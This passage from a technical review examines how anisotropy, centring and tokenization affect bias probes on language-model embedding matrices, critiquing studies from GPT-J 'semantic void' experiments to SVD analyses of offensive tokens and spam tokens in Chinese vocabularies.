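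If the individual parts of two related tokens have a cosine of 0.30, the tokens' cosine before centring is (4 + 0.30)/5 = 0.86. Unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.80 before centring and 0 after, so centring widens the gap between related and unrelated pairs from 0.06 to 0.30.

At least one real model has roughly these proportions. The blog post *Mapping the semantic void* measured the 50,257 token vectors of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and found that they are about 2 long. The mean vector has a length of 1.718, and most tokens lie about 1 away from it. Two unrelated tokens in GPT-J should therefore have a cosine of roughly 0.74.

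Other models differ a great deal. *Kronecker Embeddings* gives the average cosine between pairs of rows in six more recent matrices. The last column is 0.30 × (1 − average cosine), the amount by which an individual overlap of 0.30 would raise the cosine if all rows had the same length.

| Model | Average cosine | Visible effect of an overlap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.26 |
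| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Centring matters a lot for GPT-J and SmolLM2 but, judging by these averages, should matter very little for DeepSeek-V3. The effect of a mean vector on cosines depends on its length relative to the rows, not on its length alone. *Kronecker Embeddings* calls GPT-OSS-120B by far the most anisotropic of the six models because its mean vector is so long, but its average cosine is an unremarkable 0.05.

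### Why the rows drift together

The usual explanations start from the output-side training step, which moves the next token's vector towards the hidden state *h* and all other tokens' vectors away from it. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that a rare word is almost never the next token, so its vector is pushed away from nearly every hidden state. This happens to all rare words, so their vectors end up in the same region. In a tied model trained to translate English into German, almost all cosines between word vectors were positive, whereas word2vec vectors spread out around the origin.

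Gao and colleagues also showed that a direction pointing away from every hidden state exists exactly when all the hidden states lie on one side of some plane through the origin. They argued that layer normalization, a rescaling step inside the model, makes this arrangement very likely in practice. The vector of a word that never occurs in the training text would then drift along such a direction indefinitely.

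Biś, Podkorytov and Liu found in *Too Much in Common* (2021) that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their mean, and that most of the anisotropy comes from the whole cloud having shifted away from the origin. This shift is easy to correct by subtracting the mean.

Plain gradient descent does not move the vocabulary mean, as *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed with a short calculation. Suppose the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.7, "doctor" 0.2 and "medic" 0.1, and "nurse" comes next. The three vectors move by +0.3*h*, −0.2*h* and −0.1*h*, times the learning rate, where *h* is the model's final hidden state. These updates always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

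Most language models are trained with a different optimizer, Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. If it tripled the step for "medic" in the example, the sum would be −0.2*h* instead of zero, and the mean would move. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient, which Adam uses for this scaling, is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. When they trained the embeddings with plain gradient descent plus momentum, the mean stayed close to the origin, as the calculation predicts. This explanation also fits *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), which traced the problem to the rare tokens.

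Coupled Adam shrinks the mean vector by giving all tokens the same scaling. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the vocabulary mean from 82% of the average row length to 3%, and the correlation between the model's cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.67. I think a correlation of 0.05 is too low for the cosines to support a claim about stereotypes.

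The comparison is between two ways of training, so it doesn't show how much a researcher could recover by subtracting the mean from a finished model. Coupled Adam also left some shift in the larger models, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tied weights are the cause. That would fit Guha's observation that nearly all the models with high average cosines have tied weights. Lopardo and colleagues found that corrections from the output side dominate a tied embedding table early in training, so the table should pick up any drift that comes from the output side.

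*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) looks for a cause in the attention layers instead, but it studies the anisotropy of hidden states, which a static probe doesn't read.

### What centring changes

In the example with the shared vector of length 2, centring multiplies both the differences between cosines and the standard deviation by five, so a WEAT effect size stays the same. If real rows were this uniform, researchers who report only effect sizes could ignore the vocabulary mean.

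Real rows contain the shared vector in different proportions. Suppose the shared vector has length 2, the pleasant words have individual parts of length 1, and the unpleasant words have individual parts of length 2, perhaps because they differ in frequency. A target word unrelated to either list, with an individual part of length 1, has a cosine of 0.80 with the pleasant words and 4/√40 = 0.63 with the unpleasant ones, so its association score is 0.17 in favour of pleasantness. Nearly every other word's score would also favour pleasantness, and the component scores of ML-EAT have this problem.

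WEAT subtracts one target set's score from the other's, which removes the mean vector's effect only if that effect is the same for both sets. If the second set's words have individual parts of length 2, their cosines are 0.63 and 0.50 and their score is 0.13. WEAT then gives a difference of about 0.04 between two sets that are equally unrelated to the attributes. If the words did not vary in any other way, the effect size would be the largest possible. After centring, all these scores are 0.

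The mean vector affects a semantic axis less. The axis is a difference between vectors, so adding the same vector to every row leaves it unchanged. It does change the vectors of the words projected onto the axis, which moves the zero point. In an uncentred table, even the vocabulary mean can fall on the positive side of an axis from cruel to kind, so a positive position for "nurse" may reflect only the mean that all tokens share. Centring puts zero at the average token.

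The mean token vector depends on what the tokenizer's vocabulary contains. Gemma 3 has 262,144 tokens, including word fragments in many languages, and each counts once however rarely it occurs. A reader of *Mapping the semantic void* gave the example of a language with a hundred words for snow, whose similar vectors would pull the mean towards snow. A researcher who studies English adjectives could reasonably centre on the mean of common English words instead, which would give a somewhat different origin. Neither choice is obviously correct, so it makes sense to try both.

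*Kronecker Embeddings* describes a 2018 proposal by Mu and Viswanath to subtract the mean vector and then remove the few directions along which the vectors vary most, because these mostly encode word frequency. This improved results on language tasks, but it requires more caution in a bias probe, since a removed direction could contain part of the association under study.

### A shift that changes every cosine and no prediction

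There is a stronger argument for centring an untied unembedding matrix. Add the same vector *c* to every row. The score of token *j* becomes

(*u_j* + *c*) · *h* = *u_j · h* + *c · h*

Adding the same vector to every row of the output embedding matrix adds the same number to every token's score, so the model's probabilities stay the same for any text. It does change the cosines between rows, however. For example, two rows of length 1 at a right angle have a cosine of 0, and adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to both raises it to 0.8.

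An uncentred cosine in this matrix therefore depends partly on a shift, shared by all its rows, that has no effect on the model's output. Centring removes this dependence because versions of the matrix that differ only by such a shift are identical once centred. This argument doesn't apply to tied models, where the shift would also change the vectors that enter the first layer, or to the input matrix of an untied model.

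Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use the same fact to stabilize training. Very large scores can make training collapse through rounding errors, so their method subtracts the mean from the output vectors after every training step. A model trained this way therefore already has a centred output table. In small models, the method stabilized training better than z-loss, a common penalty on large scores.

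Score capping is an exception because it makes the probabilities depend on the position of the mean. Gemma 2 replaces each score *l* with 30 × tanh(*l*/30), which keeps all scores between −30 and 30. Scores of 10 and 20 become about 9.6 and 17.5, which are 7.8 apart. If a shift first adds 20 to both, they become about 22.8 and 26.1, only 3.3 apart, so the probabilities change.

### Asking models to define the mean

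The vocabulary mean lies in the same space as the token vectors, so an experimenter can substitute it for a token's vector in a prompt and ask the model what it means. *Mapping the semantic void* did this with GPT-J. Such an experiment is not a static probe because it runs the model, but readers can easily mistake its results for measurements of the embedding table.

Prompted for "a typical definition" of the mean token vector, GPT-J produced "a person who is not a member of a group". The author then sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the mean. Close to the mean, nearly all definitions were about belonging to groups. Around distance 1, where the real tokens lie, some definitions were also about power, authority and states of being. Further out, definitions involving religious orders, royalty, holes, and small round objects appeared, and beyond about 500 the definitions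 returned to group membership.

The follow-up post *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiment to sixteen open models. Eight of them defined some point, in identical words, as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Others mentioned the Church of England, the clergy, Jews or communist parties. The author also reported a point at distance 5 from GPT-J's mean where many nearby points had definitions about making holes or the sexual degradation of women.

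The author suggested that these results reflect a primitive and "rather bizarre" ontology, and described some of the later interpretations as free association. One could also read the results more strongly, as the model's ideology, with exclusion at the centre of its concepts and misogyny near it.

The geometry gives little support to either reading. The author described the tokens as lying where two spherical shells intersect, but accepted readers' point that any cloud of random points in thousands of dimensions looks like this if its centre is away from the origin. The length of the mean is a real finding, since 50,257 random vectors of length 2 centred on the origin would have a mean of length about 0.009. But it is the anisotropy already described, which has causes in the optimizer unrelated to groups or religion.

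The sampled points also have no neighbourhood of related words for the definition to draw on. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at a right angle to every token's direction from the mean, so a random point at distance 1 from the mean is about √2 from nearly every token, as far from "priest" as from "broccoli". A reader objected to the sexual cluster on the grounds that anyone who samples enough random points will find some striking ones, and the author had run hundreds of these experiments.

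Several readers pointed to layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length before each of the model's layers uses it, so the layers receive mostly the vector's direction. The vector's cosine with the mean falls from 0.998 at distance 0.1 from the mean to 0.86 at distance 1 and 0.17 at distance 10. The apparent layers of meaning around the mean could partly reflect this gradual change from the mean's direction to a random one.

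The author replied that the same definitions appear without any artificial vector. Asked to define an empty pair of quotation marks, GPT-J again described a member of a group, two Pythia models again described a non-Mormon, and the base version of GPT-4 answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy". This shows that layer normalization can't be the whole explanation, but it weakens the ideological reading at least as much, because a definition that appears without the vector can't be evidence of what the vector means.

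Most plausibly, the models are completing a dictionary entry with no information about the word. A reader of the second post suggested that the model looks back for the word, finds nothing usable, and resorts to phrases that fit almost any definition. Another reader blamed the low sampling temperature, which makes the model choose the most likely next word each time. Each word in "A person who is not a member of the" is a bland choice, and few continuations are likely after it.

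The effects of changing the prompt support the same conclusion. Replacing "is" with "would be" changed GPT-J's definition of the mean from a non-member of a group to a member of one. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of definitions near the mean were "to be" or "to become", with no mention of people or groups. Pythia-6.9b defined its mean as a delicate piece of wood, bone or metal.

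None of this explains why Mormons and communists appear so often while Democrats and Republicans never do. That pattern may be worth investigating in the training text. One reader tried the empty string on cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y".

### The mean of a set of words

A concept mean is useful because the peculiarities of single words partly cancel. The vector for "peace" also reflects treaties and the vector for "love" also reflects tennis scores, but in an average of eight pleasant words, each vector has a weight of only one eighth.

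Averaging word vectors into a concept mean shrinks their individual parts but leaves the shared vector intact. If the shared vector has length 2 and eight words have unrelated individual parts of length 1, the individual part of their mean has length 1/√8, or about 0.35. Two concept means built from entirely unrelated words then have a cosine of 4/4.125 = 0.97. A cosine of 0.97 between "religion" and "violence" could therefore come entirely from the shared vector, so centring is even more important for concept means than for single words.

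Centring doesn't make the numbers comparable with ordinary cosines. If a word has a centred cosine of 0.30 with each of the eight words, its average cosine with them is 0.30, but its cosine with their mean is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.85. Both figures describe the same data, so a paper has to specify which it reports.

A concept mean hides the spread of the individual cosines, which was also Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's objection to WEAT. A word with a cosine of 0.80 with "peace" and 0 with the other seven words has the same average, 0.10, as a word with a cosine of 0.10 with all eight. The simplest safeguard is to print the individual cosines.

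### Words in pieces

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. A common name such as "Emily" soon becomes one token, but a rare name or a neopronoun may remain split into several tokens. For example, "xem" can split into "x" and "em".

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces gives the word a single vector, but the model never uses it. The model processes the pieces in order, and its layers compute their combined meaning. The subword mean ignores order, so "overtake" and "takeover" would have the same vector if a tokenizer split both into the same two pieces. The mean also reflects the other uses of each piece. If "Tanisha" splits into "Tan" and "isha", half of its vector comes from a token that also occurs in text about leather and sunbathing.

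Sharing a piece makes two words' mean vectors more similar. If "Lakisha" splits into "Lak" and "isha", and "Tanisha" into "Tan" and "isha", their centred cosine is 0.5 even when the three pieces are unrelated. *Kronecker Embeddings* found this problem with "magnet", "magnetize" and related words, several of which shared a first piece, and excluded that family from its cleaner comparison.

Splitting also weakens real associations. Suppose a single-token name has a centred cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words. If another name has two unrelated pieces and only one of them has that association, the cosine for its subword mean is 0.21, or 0.17 with three pieces. A WEAT that compares mostly whole names from one group with mostly split names from another can therefore produce a difference in pleasantness that comes from the tokenizer.

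This matters because tokenizers split some groups' names more often than others'. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied US first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. Predominantly female and non-white names were less frequent in the training text, and tokenizers tend to split infrequent names. In BERT, racial bias had a rank correlation of 0.49 with name frequency, and rarer names of minority groups were more associated with unpleasantness.

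A name's demographic group, frequency and number of tokens are correlated, so separating their effects requires a controlled comparison. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) substituted first names in questions about everyday social situations. Demographic group and number of tokens each affected the models' answers when the other factors were held constant. Tokenization therefore accounts for part, but not all, of what looks like name bias.

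Ovalle and colleagues (2024) found in *Tokenization Matters* that splitting neopronouns into pieces contributes to models' failure to use them correctly. Changes to tokenization and training raised accuracy from about 14% to 58%. All three studies ran their models on text, so they don't directly measure the error in a mean of subword vectors. They do show that the number of pieces can matter even when the model has the chance to combine them.

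A researcher can match the two groups of names on the number of tokens, or run the model on many sentences and average the name's hidden states, which makes the probe contextual. Using only single-token names is simpler and avoids subword means. But it removes mostly rare names, so the names left for a minority group are those that were common in the training text, which may well be the ones with the least bias.

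## Social and evaluative associations found in embedding matrices

Most of the associations described so far come from word2vec and GloVe. Far fewer researchers have looked for them in the embedding matrices of language models, and few of those used WEAT. The best evidence is about evaluation in general, meaning whether a word lies towards "good" or "bad", with much less on particular social groups.

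### Comparing rows with survey ratings

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether a word's position on a semantic axis in the embedding matrix matches how people rate the word. They used an existing survey in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on 40 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers dropped 59 words that are not single tokens and twelve scales on which the ratings varied too much, including liberal–conservative, leaving 301 words and 28 scales.

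For each scale, an axis was built from ten pairs of opposites, and the cosine was computed between that axis and every word's row in the embedding matrix. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The correlation between the cosines and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

At a correlation of 0.7, the cosine accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and at 0.3 for only 9%. Toney-Wails and Caliskan got a correlation of 0.88 for pleasantness with standalone word vectors, but they picked words whose pleasantness is uncontroversial. A scale like bland–savory is harder to apply to "army", for people as well as for models. The vocabulary mean probably didn't distort these correlations much, because adding the same amount to every word's cosine doesn't change a correlation.

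The match was moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. One possible reason is that two of the three Llama models have untied weights, so the input table, which Kozlowski and colleagues analyzed, is separate from the output table. Lopardo and colleagues found that input tables change more slowly during training and keep more of their random starting values. This is only a guess, because the model families differ in many other ways.

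Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which goes further than centring by rescaling the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction. If the rows vary twice as much along one direction as along another, whitening halves the first relative to the second. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between axes, which whitening removes, carries real meaning. That seems plausible, but whitening also magnifies the directions in which the rows vary least, and these may contain mostly noise. Either way, whitening the embeddings before a bias probe can make the probe less accurate.

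### Many scales, few directions

Words that people rate as soft also tend to be rated as kind, so the two scales are correlated. Kozlowski and colleagues computed this correlation for every pair of the 28 scales, once from survey ratings of 301 words and once from the positions of those words in Gemma 3 12B. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82, or at 0.73 when the model's set was computed from its whole vocabulary.

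They also compared the axes directly. Many pairs of axes are almost at right angles, with cosines below 0.05, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations, so scales that go together in people's ratings tend to have axes that point in similar directions. The comparisons are not independent evidence, because if the rows varied equally in all directions, the correlation between positions on two axes would equal the cosine between the axes.

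Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that ratings on dozens of such scales mostly reduce to three underlying ones, which they call evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In the Gemma models, the first three principal components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated.

The first component was clearly evaluation, with bad–good as its strongest scale in all three models. The second component's strongest scales were blank–colorful and bland–savory, which didn't match potency. Its extreme words included "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other. The third was roughly activity, running from "calm" and "slow" to "rapid" and "danger".

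Unfavourable associations on several axes may not be separate evidence of bias. If a probe places the word for some nationality towards the cruel, ugly, foolish and sick ends of four axes, the results may be little more than one unfavourable evaluation measured four times, rather than four stereotypes. To claim a specific association, such as one with foolishness, a researcher would have to show that it remains after removing the word's position on the good–bad axis.

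### Moving a word and asking again

The "winter" experiment described earlier tested whether these positions affect a model's answers. To get a baseline, Kozlowski and colleagues supplied the beginning of the model's answer, so that the next token should be either "kind" or "cruel". They divided the probability of "kind" by the combined probability of "kind" and "cruel", then averaged this ratio over the scale's ten pairs of opposites and over both orders of naming each pair.

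They then changed only the word's row. They added a vector 0.35 times as long as the row along one axis, such as ugly to beautiful, and scaled the row back to its original length. If "winter" starts at a right angle to the beauty axis, it ends with a cosine of 0.33 with that axis and still has a cosine of 0.94 with its old position. If "winter" also starts at a right angle to the kindness axis, and that axis has a cosine of 0.3 with the beauty axis, "winter" also moves by about 0.10 towards "kind". Kozlowski and colleagues repeated this for all 28 axes and measured how the answers changed on every other scale.

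The side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes in all three Gemma models. Unrelated axes serve as a built-in control, because if any disturbance of the row had shifted the answers about equally, axes at right angles would have shown effects as large as aligned ones.

A cosine shift of 0.33 is large, however, matching the overlap between some of the most closely related axes. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the size so that the model's output stayed coherent and the word kept its meaning. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses this kind of information in the row, but not how much a stereotype matters if it shifts a word by only 0.02. The model also had to choose between two words, which is quite different from writing about a person.

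### Names that cluster by gender and region

A researcher using a semantic axis must decide in advance which contrast to look for. Khatir and colleagues instead identified groups from the embeddings themselves. They applied this method to Llama 3, the older models ALBERT and T5, and, for comparison, GloVe.

They first connected each token to its *k* nearest neighbours and gave each connection a weight:

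weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(−max(0, *d*(*i*, *j*) − *ρ_i*) / *σ_i*)

Here *d* is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) and *ρ_i* is the distance from token *i* to its nearest neighbour. They set *σ_i* so that the weights of the token's connections add up to log₂ *k*. The weights therefore depend on distance relative to the token's surroundings, and the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. This corrects for differences in density across the space, but it also means that a token with no closely related tokens still gets a strong connection.

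Khatir and colleagues then grouped the tokens with the Louvain method, a standard way to find communities in networks. It starts with each token in its own community and moves tokens into their neighbours' communities as long as this raises modularity, a score that compares the weight of the connections inside communities with the weight expected from random connections. They ran the method for several values of *k*, the number of neighbours, because fewer neighbours give finer groups. In ALBERT, 100 neighbours gave 8 communities, 75 gave 133, and 6 gave 8,626.

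Personal names and place names formed communities, which split into first and last names, men's and women's names, and names from different countries or regions. To check this, Khatir and colleagues used a database of about 730,000 first names and 983,000 last names that lists their gender and popularity by country. For ALBERT's communities of names and places, the average precision (the share of a community's tokens that belong there according to the databases) was 0.81 at the coarser level and 0.76 at two finer ones.

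Part of this precision comes from how they selected the communities. They classed a community as names only if at least 70% of its tokens were among the most popular names of some country, so the share of names could not fall below 0.7. They then labelled it with the best-fitting country. The grouping is still real, since random sets of tokens would almost never pass the filter, but the precision figures somewhat overstate how clean it is.

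In a two-dimensional plot, the communities also ran roughly from Japan on one side to Europe and the United States on the other. Such plots can distort the distances between far-apart groups, so this ordering is weaker evidence than the communities themselves, which Khatir and colleagues computed in the full space.

Pakistani and Swedish names appear in different contexts, so an embedding matrix that reflects usage should separate them. This grouping is not itself a stereotype, but it makes it easier for later layers to treat a whole group of names alike, because one direction in the embedding space can identify most of them.

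### Replacing the rows of South Asian names

Khatir and colleagues tried to use the communities to reduce ethnicity bias. They computed the joint mean and standard deviation of the rows for Indian and Pakistani names, then replaced each row with a random draw around that mean, using 0.7 times the original standard deviation. This keeps "Sharma" among the South Asian names but removes whatever distinguished it from the others.

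They measured the effect on the nationality questions of BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions about people. They rewrote these as fill-in-the-blank questions and discarded every one that the original model passed. For each remaining question, they checked whether the original or the edited model was more likely to give the biased answer.

| Model | Original model less biased | Edited model less biased |
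|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 26% | 74% |
| ALBERT-xxl | 28% | 72% |
| T5-3B | 28% | 72% |
| T5-11B | 24% | 76% |

Each row adds up to 100% because the two models compete on the same questions, and a model can win by being only slightly less biased. The gaps between the two columns therefore don't measure how much bias fell or how many biased answers became unbiased, though Khatir and colleagues describe them as a reduction in bias of 44 to 52%.

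The selection of questions also favours the edited model. The test includes only questions on which the original model did badly, partly by chance, so even an edit that only added random noise to the answers would beat the original on more than half of them. The test also leaves out questions that the original model answered fairly and the edited one did not. A useful control would be to apply the same edit to Scandinavian names, for example, and measure how often the resulting model beats the original.

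It is also unclear why this edit should work. It leaves the group's mean roughly unchanged, so if South Asian names as a group were closer to unpleasant words before, they still are. A WEAT might even give a larger effect size afterwards, because the names now vary less. If the edit does reduce bias on BBQ, the bias was probably not in the group's average position, which most static probes measure.

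To check for damage, Khatir and colleagues trained the models to label words by part of speech, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. In a more drastic test with ALBERT-base, they replaced the embedding of every token in a community with the community's midpoint, so that "James", "John" and "Alex" could all become identical. They then trained the model on the GLUE language benchmark and the harder SuperGLUE. Its scores rose slightly on all eight GLUE tasks they report and were mixed on SuperGLUE.

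That result suggests caution in interpreting small differences between names, because a model can do without much of the detail in its embedding rows, at least on these tasks. However, the benchmarks rarely depend on telling "James" from "John", and the training may have restored some of the lost distinctions.

### Singular vectors and words withheld from publication

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, makes a more alarming claim, that the unembedding matrix of one popular model contains groups of objectionable words which post-training doesn't remove. The method is singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix *W* as a product:

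*W* = *U S V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. The first is the direction along which the tokens' scores have the largest sum of squares, and each later column is the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *S* lists how large the scores are overall along each direction. Each column of *U* gives every token a value for the matching direction, and the tokens with the highest values are those whose scores rise most when the hidden state moves that way.

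Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many of the lists have a recognizable theme. One direction in GPT-OSS has software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", several in Gemma have words spelled as in old printed books, with the long s that looks like an f, and several in Qwen have Korean characters. Miyashita judged the words in some of Qwen's other lists too offensive to print, and found similar lists in both the base and instruction-tuned models.

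Outsiders can't assess this from the paper. Miyashita withholds the words, although researchers can ask for them, and gives no criteria for what counts as offensive. There was no second judge, and the paper doesn't give the number of offensive words in each list. A list with two slurs among unrelated words would mean something quite different from a list of 20 slurs.

The evidence for a distinct region of offensive vocabulary is thin. The paper measures coherence as the average cosine between the tokens in a list. This average is below 0.20 for the offensive lists, compared with up to 0.88 for Gemma's old spellings, and Miyashita describes the offensive lists as spanning unrelated subjects. The matrix is not centred, so part of even the offensive lists' low average may come from the vocabulary mean.

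Lack of centring matters less for the directions themselves. In an uncentred matrix, the first direction tends to point along the mean, and the others are at right angles to it. In Qwen, the first singular value is almost six times the second, as a long mean vector would produce. If that is the cause, centring would mostly remove the first direction and leave the rest nearly unchanged.

A bigger problem is that Miyashita printed only the top of each list. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because multiplying a column of *U* and the matching column of *V* by −1 leaves the product unchanged, so the bottom of each list is as meaningful as the top. The finding that Gemma and GPT-OSS have no offensive lists is therefore based on at most 600 tokens per model, from one end of each direction.

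The arbitrary sign may also explain a difference between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models, from which Miyashita concludes that post-training reassigned some directions. These directions had brackets and punctuation at the top in the base model, but words from several languages in the instruction-tuned one. A sign flip would completely change the list even if the matrix had hardly changed. In addition, Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are close together, so a small change to the matrix can mix neighbouring directions.

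Miyashita takes the offensive lists as a sign that such words were over-represented in Gemma's training text, and the old spellings as a sign that the text contained many historical books. But rare tokens can produce the same pattern. Gao and colleagues showed that training pushes the output vectors of rare words in a common direction, and a large group of tokens that point the same way will appear near the top of a singular value decomposition. The old spellings may therefore be prominent because they were rare in the training text.

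### Reading training data from the token list

A vocabulary can provide evidence about its training text even without the vectors. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in 9 vocabularies. A tokenizer creates a token for a long phrase only if the phrase is frequent in the text used to build it, so a token for the name of a gambling website suggests that this text was polluted.

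Six experts labelled the tokens of GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to label the others with the help of search results.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 1, 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

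Most of GPT-4o's polluted tokens advertise gambling (459) or pornography (219). The definition of "polluted" is broad and includes phrases like "watch online" and others that are merely odd. Llama 3 has a high share of polluted tokens only because it has about a hundred long Chinese tokens in total. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites an early report that two of the prominent non-spam tokens were "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", which suggests that the training data contained a lot of text from state-controlled media.

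GPT-OSS uses the GPT-4o vocabulary, so the two methods give conflicting results about which model is worse. Miyashita found offensive lists in Qwen and none in GPT-OSS, but the token lists of Zhang and colleagues make GPT-OSS look far worse, at least in Chinese. A second measurement in Miyashita's paper partly explains the conflict. It scores every token by how strongly it takes part in all the directions together, and Chinese lottery and gambling strings were among the lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS. A vocabulary can therefore contain a lot of spam that doesn't show up in the leading directions.

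The low scores fit with how OpenAI's models handle these tokens. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it correctly explained 88.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones. It could repeat 96.0% of the normal tokens and 54.2% of the polluted ones. This is probably because the spam was much rarer in the model's training text than in the tokenizer's. A token list is evidence about the text used to build the tokenizer, and developers may filter the model's training text differently.

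Zhang and colleagues also estimated how frequent the polluted phrases were. The tokenizer adds frequent pieces first, so a token's number in the list roughly indicates its frequency. Using this method on a public dataset, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages mentioning one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this directly. When they mixed such pages into another dataset at that rate, the name received a similar token number (181,497, compared with 185,946 in GPT-4o).

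They add that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello". This ratio seems to be mostly an artifact of their formula, which multiplies frequency by length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, a factor of 2.5. The two tokens' ID numbers differ by less than 2%, which implies similar frequencies.

### What carries over to other models

Comparing the cosines between tokens across models can help show whether an association in one model's embedding table also exists in another's. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. They picked the same 20,000 random tokens in each model, computed the cosine for every pair, and correlated one model's cosines with another's. This works even if the models' vectors have different numbers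 of dimensions.

Correlations were high among the four sizes of GPT-2 and among the Llama 3 models, but low among the three sizes of Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues have no explanation for the exception. In the untied Llama models (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B), the unembedding matrices matched the other models, but the input tables showed low correlations. Whether a study's result is likely to carry over to other models therefore depends on which table it used.

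They also described each token as a weighted mixture of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. The weights were very similar for most tokens, including in Gemma 2. But Gemma 2 again differed from the other models on another local measure, the number of dimensions that a token's neighbourhood fills.

Khatir and colleagues counted how many of a token's nearest neighbours two models have in common. Llama 3 3B and T5-3B, which come from different families, shared 66% of the nearest three and 53% of the nearest fifty. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 1B, from the same family, shared 57% of the nearest three and only 31% of the nearest fifty, though these figures come from the input tables, and the 70B model's input and output embeddings are untied. Many of the nearest neighbours are presumably spelling variants such as "Cat" and "cats", and agreement on those is weak evidence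 about stereotypes.

An association in the unembedding matrix of Llama 3 8B will probably also appear in that of the 70B model, so finding it there is less informative. Models in a family probably share much of their training text, as Lee and colleagues assume, so finding the same stereotype in five Llama models is closer to one observation than to five. Each size of Gemma 2, however, needs to be tested separately.

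High correlations can also hide differences that matter for a bias probe. A set of 20,000 tokens has about 200 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated words, while a WEAT with eight words in each list uses only 256 cosines. Those 256 could differ between two models without visibly changing the overall correlation.

### How little post-training changes

Lee and colleagues included both base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, and the correlation between the two versions of each model was always close to 1. In Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita found the same lists of tokens before and after post-training, and coherence differed by less than 0.003. Miyashita cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning updates only 5 to 30% of parameters and leaves the rest essentially unchanged.

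The claim that post-training leaves the token table nearly intact is therefore well supported, including for models larger than the two small ones in Miyashita's comparison. An assistant will keep most of the associations in its base model's table. Kozlowski and colleagues found their survey correlations in instruction-tuned models, but the base models would probably have given similar ones.

Miyashita concludes that safety tests on instruction-tuned models may miss problems from pretraining, and recommends checking the embedding matrix before release. The persistence of offensive words in the matrix is a weak argument for this. A model needs vectors for slurs to recognize them, for example when moderating a forum. Post-training can make a model avoid a word by changing the layers that produce the hidden state, without changing the word's row in the matrix.

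### The scarcity of direct WEATs

No published study seems to have run a Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), including any of the ten by Caliskan and colleagues, on the embedding matrix of a 2025 or 2026 generative model. The closest studies measure something else.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran a WEAT on 20 job postings with assertive language and 20 with cooperative language. The assertive postings were closer to male terms, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. But the vectors came from Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, which turn a whole text into one vector and are separate from the chat models the paper studies. The paper treats the result as indirect evidence about those chat models.

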